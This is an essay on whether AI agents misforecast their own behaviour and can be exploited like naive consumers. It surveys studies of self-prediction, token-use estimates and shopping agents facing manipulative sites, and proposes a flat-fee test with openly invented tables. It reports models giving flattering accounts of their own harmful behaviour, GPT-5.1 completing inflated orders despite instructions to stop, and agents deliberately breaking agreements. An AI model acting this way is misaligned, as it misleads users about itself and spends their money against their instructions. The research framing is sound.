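The models' predictions of their own behaviour had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04) when they were given only a description of the situation. Showing them the exact questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking the same models what "capable AI agents in general" would do predicted their behaviour just as well (0.28), and averaging other models' predictions about *themselves* predicted it slightly better (0.35). The models' predictions seem to reflect a rough idea of how AI assistants behave,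 with little information about what is peculiar to each model. The frontier models did not clearly predict their own behaviour better than the smaller models did, though the data can't rule out a small advantage.

Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than when asked about AI agents in general. This resembles a naive customer's optimism, but none of the nine tests concerned choices over time. A model that denies it would lie under pressure may not overestimate how often it will use a subscription.

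Forecasts of computing use are closer to the gym members' forecasts of their visits. AI companies often charge by the token, a unit of text a few characters long, and an agent can use millions on a long task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to estimate their token use before they began. The estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model systematically guessed too low. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) asked agents for ranges that should have contained the true figure 90% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 52.7% of the time.

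Part of this error is unavoidable. Bai and colleagues found that across four runs at the same problem, the highest token count was about twice the lowest on average, and occasionally as much as thirty times the lowest. At the start of a task, Ouyang and colleagues' purpose-built statistical predictor did no better on average than the best rival method. But random variation would make an agent guess too high about as often as too low, so it doesn't explain why the guesses were low on average.

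Gym members overestimate how often they will go, so they overpay on flat fees. Even without a present bias, an agent that underestimates its use would tend to make the opposite mistake and pay by the unit when a flat fee would have been cheaper. A seller could exploit such an agent with a low entry price and a high price per use, as card issuers do with borrowers who expect to repay early.

### What shopping agents lose

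Most experiments with shopping agents involve a single purchase, so they test whether a seller can mislead an agent, not whether its preferences change. For *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces where each task had exactly one best product for the user. Agents bought it 78.6% of the time in neutral versions of the sites, but only 17.3% when the sites used eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings and preselected extras. Revealing part of the price late, with no other technique, led GPT-5.6-Terra at a low reasoning setting to buy the wrong product in 35 of 60 attempts. Like the naive bank customers in Gabaix and Laibson's model, the agent misjudged the price, not its own future behaviour.

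A user may not notice when an agent loses them money. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) added unrequested items to agents' shopping carts or raised the order total by 20%. GPT-5.1 went ahead with the inflated orders even when instructed to stop if the total didn't add up. The automated scoring counted those purchases as completed tasks.

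Researchers disagree about whether better models resist manipulative designs more. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) found that these designs worked on most agents in about 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people. Larger models and longer reasoning made agents more susceptible. Li and colleagues found the reverse, with GPT-5.6-Sol buying the best product 51.7% of the time at a low reasoning setting and 90% at a high one.

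The results may differ because the studies tested different generations of models. Cuvin and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5, and in Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 never found the best product when the sales techniques were on. Newer models may use their extra reasoning to check what a site shows them. But the improvement is fragile. When the catalogue grew to 2,112 products, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 90% of attempts without the techniques but failed all 50 attempts with them. In each of those 50 attempts, it stopped at the first of 88 pages of results.

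Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested something closer to a subscription, a simulated car-rental market in which language models played both the customers and the sellers. Each contract included a preselected extra costing up to $12. Cancelling it online took two minutes but had to be done before a deadline buried in the terms. The model customers opened the terms on 82.5% of days, far more often than people do, but cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals. At the full $12, the missed cancellations would cost them an average of about $7.70 per rental.

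Poor follow-through seems to explain the customers' missed cancellations better than a change of preference does, so the comparison with a present-biased subscriber who keeps meaning to cancel may be misleading. When a second model read the terms, recommended a plan and set reminders, the customers cancelled in time on 93% of rentals, though they still had to cancel themselves. Reminders should have helped much less if the customers had stopped wanting to cancel when the moment came. When a seller accepted cancellations only by telephone, even customers with an assistant cancelled in time on no more than 13% of rentals.

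Other experiments on how models handle deals have had mixed results. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), model customers dealt repeatedly with better-informed sellers and ended up with substantially less than the $102 they would have had by staying out of the market. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), model customers were fairly hard to exploit because they usually retaliated when the other side broke an agreement. They also broke many agreements themselves, and a preliminary analysis classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate. A deliberate breach is a change of mind only if the model intended to comply when it agreed, so one would need to know its plan at that point to tell.

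### What "later" means for a model

A gym member who signs up on Sunday is the same person on Tuesday, with some memory of what she intended. A language model might make its later choice in the same conversation, where it can read its plan and everything that has happened since, or in a new conversation, with or without notes from the first. The company might also have replaced the model in the meantime, in which case a different answer is more like a disagreement between two people than a change of mind.

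A model with no record of its earlier plan can't detect when it departs from that plan. Its user can still lose money, because the contract from the first conversation continues to bind her in the second. A test for exploitation should therefore check whether the same account pays for both choices.

The prompt also sets the date, so an experimenter can simulate a month in a few minutes. It is uncertain how well the results would carry over to an agent that works for a real month. But the experimenter can return a model to exactly the same day hundreds of times, which Halevy could not do with his students.

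### A hypothetical test with a flat fee

Suppose an AI agent keeps a small firm's accounts for a simulated 30-day month. Each day it can check that day's entries against a commercial database. Like a workout, a check takes extra effort that day and brings a benefit later, because it makes errors in the month-end report less likely. The database costs either $60 for the month or $4 per check, so the two plans cost the same at 15 checks.

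On day 0, the experimenter asks one copy of the agent which days it should run a check, and another how many checks it will have run by the end of the month. She uses separate copies so that stating a plan doesn't influence the prediction. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a suitable kind of prompt, which tells a model to predict what its "future self" will conclude after reasoning, without solving the problem yet. She asks a third copy to predict what a capable AI agent would do in general, to check whether the second copy's prediction draws on anything specific to this model. The agent then chooses a contract and works through the month.

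If it runs n checks, its overpayment is the amount it paid minus the smaller of $60 and $4 × n. These invented results show how either kind of wrong forecast could cost the firm money:

| Predicted checks | Contract chosen | Checks run | Paid | Cheapest price for the same use | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Flat fee | 11 | $60 | $44 | $16 |
| 10 | Per check | 24 | $96 | $60 | $36 |
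| 11 | Per check | 11 | $44 | $44 | $0 |

One month is weak evidence, because even a perfect forecaster sometimes overpays. Suppose an agent is equally likely to need 10 checks or 20. Both contracts then cost $60 on average, and whichever it chooses, it will overpay by $20 in half of the months. The experimenter should therefore repeat the month many times and compare the average costs of the chosen contract and the other one. She should also assign the contracts at random in some runs, since an agent might run more checks when each one is free. As with the gym, part of what looks like overpayment might then be payment for useful checks.

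Even a consistent overpayment would show only that the agent forecasts badly. To find out whether its preferences change, the experimenter has to separate reversals from noise. Suppose the agent would agree to a given check 80% of the time, whenever she asked. If she asked once in advance and once on the day, the answers would differ in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though its preferences hadn't changed. She should ask the same question many times on each date and see whether the share of agreements changes.

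Suppose the share of agreements falls from 80% to 50% by day 20. The cause could be that the work is now due today, or that the agent has 20 days of records in its context. To separate these causes, the experimenter can ask about a check due today and one due in ten days, in both the long conversation and a new one that describes the same situation. The table gives the share of agreements expected under each simple explanation.

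| | Fresh, due in ten days | Fresh, due today | Long, due in ten days | Long, due today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Present bias | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Accumulated context | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

A real agent might show a mixture. It might also show no present bias because extra work today doesn't burden it. The experimenter could then have it choose for a user who has to do the work herself, though the result might reflect the agent's assumptions about the user.

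A stricter test would check whether the agent accepts a sure loss. A dealer could offer it the two trades from the earlier example, in which the agent pays $1 to swap $100 on day 30 for $120 on day 31, then swaps back on day 30. An agent that accepts both offers has lost a dollar for nothing. But an agent that decided by tossing a coin would accept both a quarter of the time, so the experimenter needs a comparison in which the dealer makes both offers on day 0. If agents lose the dollar just as often in that comparison, the dealer can exploit them, but dynamic inconsistency isn't the reason.

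### Who bears the loss

The points in the marshmallow experiment had no value outside it, but an agent that shops with a real account spends its user's money. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) concludes from simulated negotiations that users with weaker agents would lose money to those with stronger ones. If an agent uses more tokens than it predicted, its user pays for the extra tokens under per-token pricing, even if the task fails, while the AI company bears the extra cost under a flat subscription.

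*The Confidence Game* (2026) estimates how much users lose by taking an agent's account of its own abilities at face value. The loss ranges from 36% of the possible gains when all agents are able to 562% when none are, and a loss above 100% leaves the user worse off than having no agent. The paper calls these users naive, but they misjudge the agent rather than their own self-control.

The loss falls on the user, not the agent, so it is in one way easier to judge than a gym member's loss, which depends on which day's preferences count. If a user has told her agent to get the checks done as cheaply as possible, the experimenter can compare the agent's choices on every date with that instruction, whatever the agent seems to prefer.
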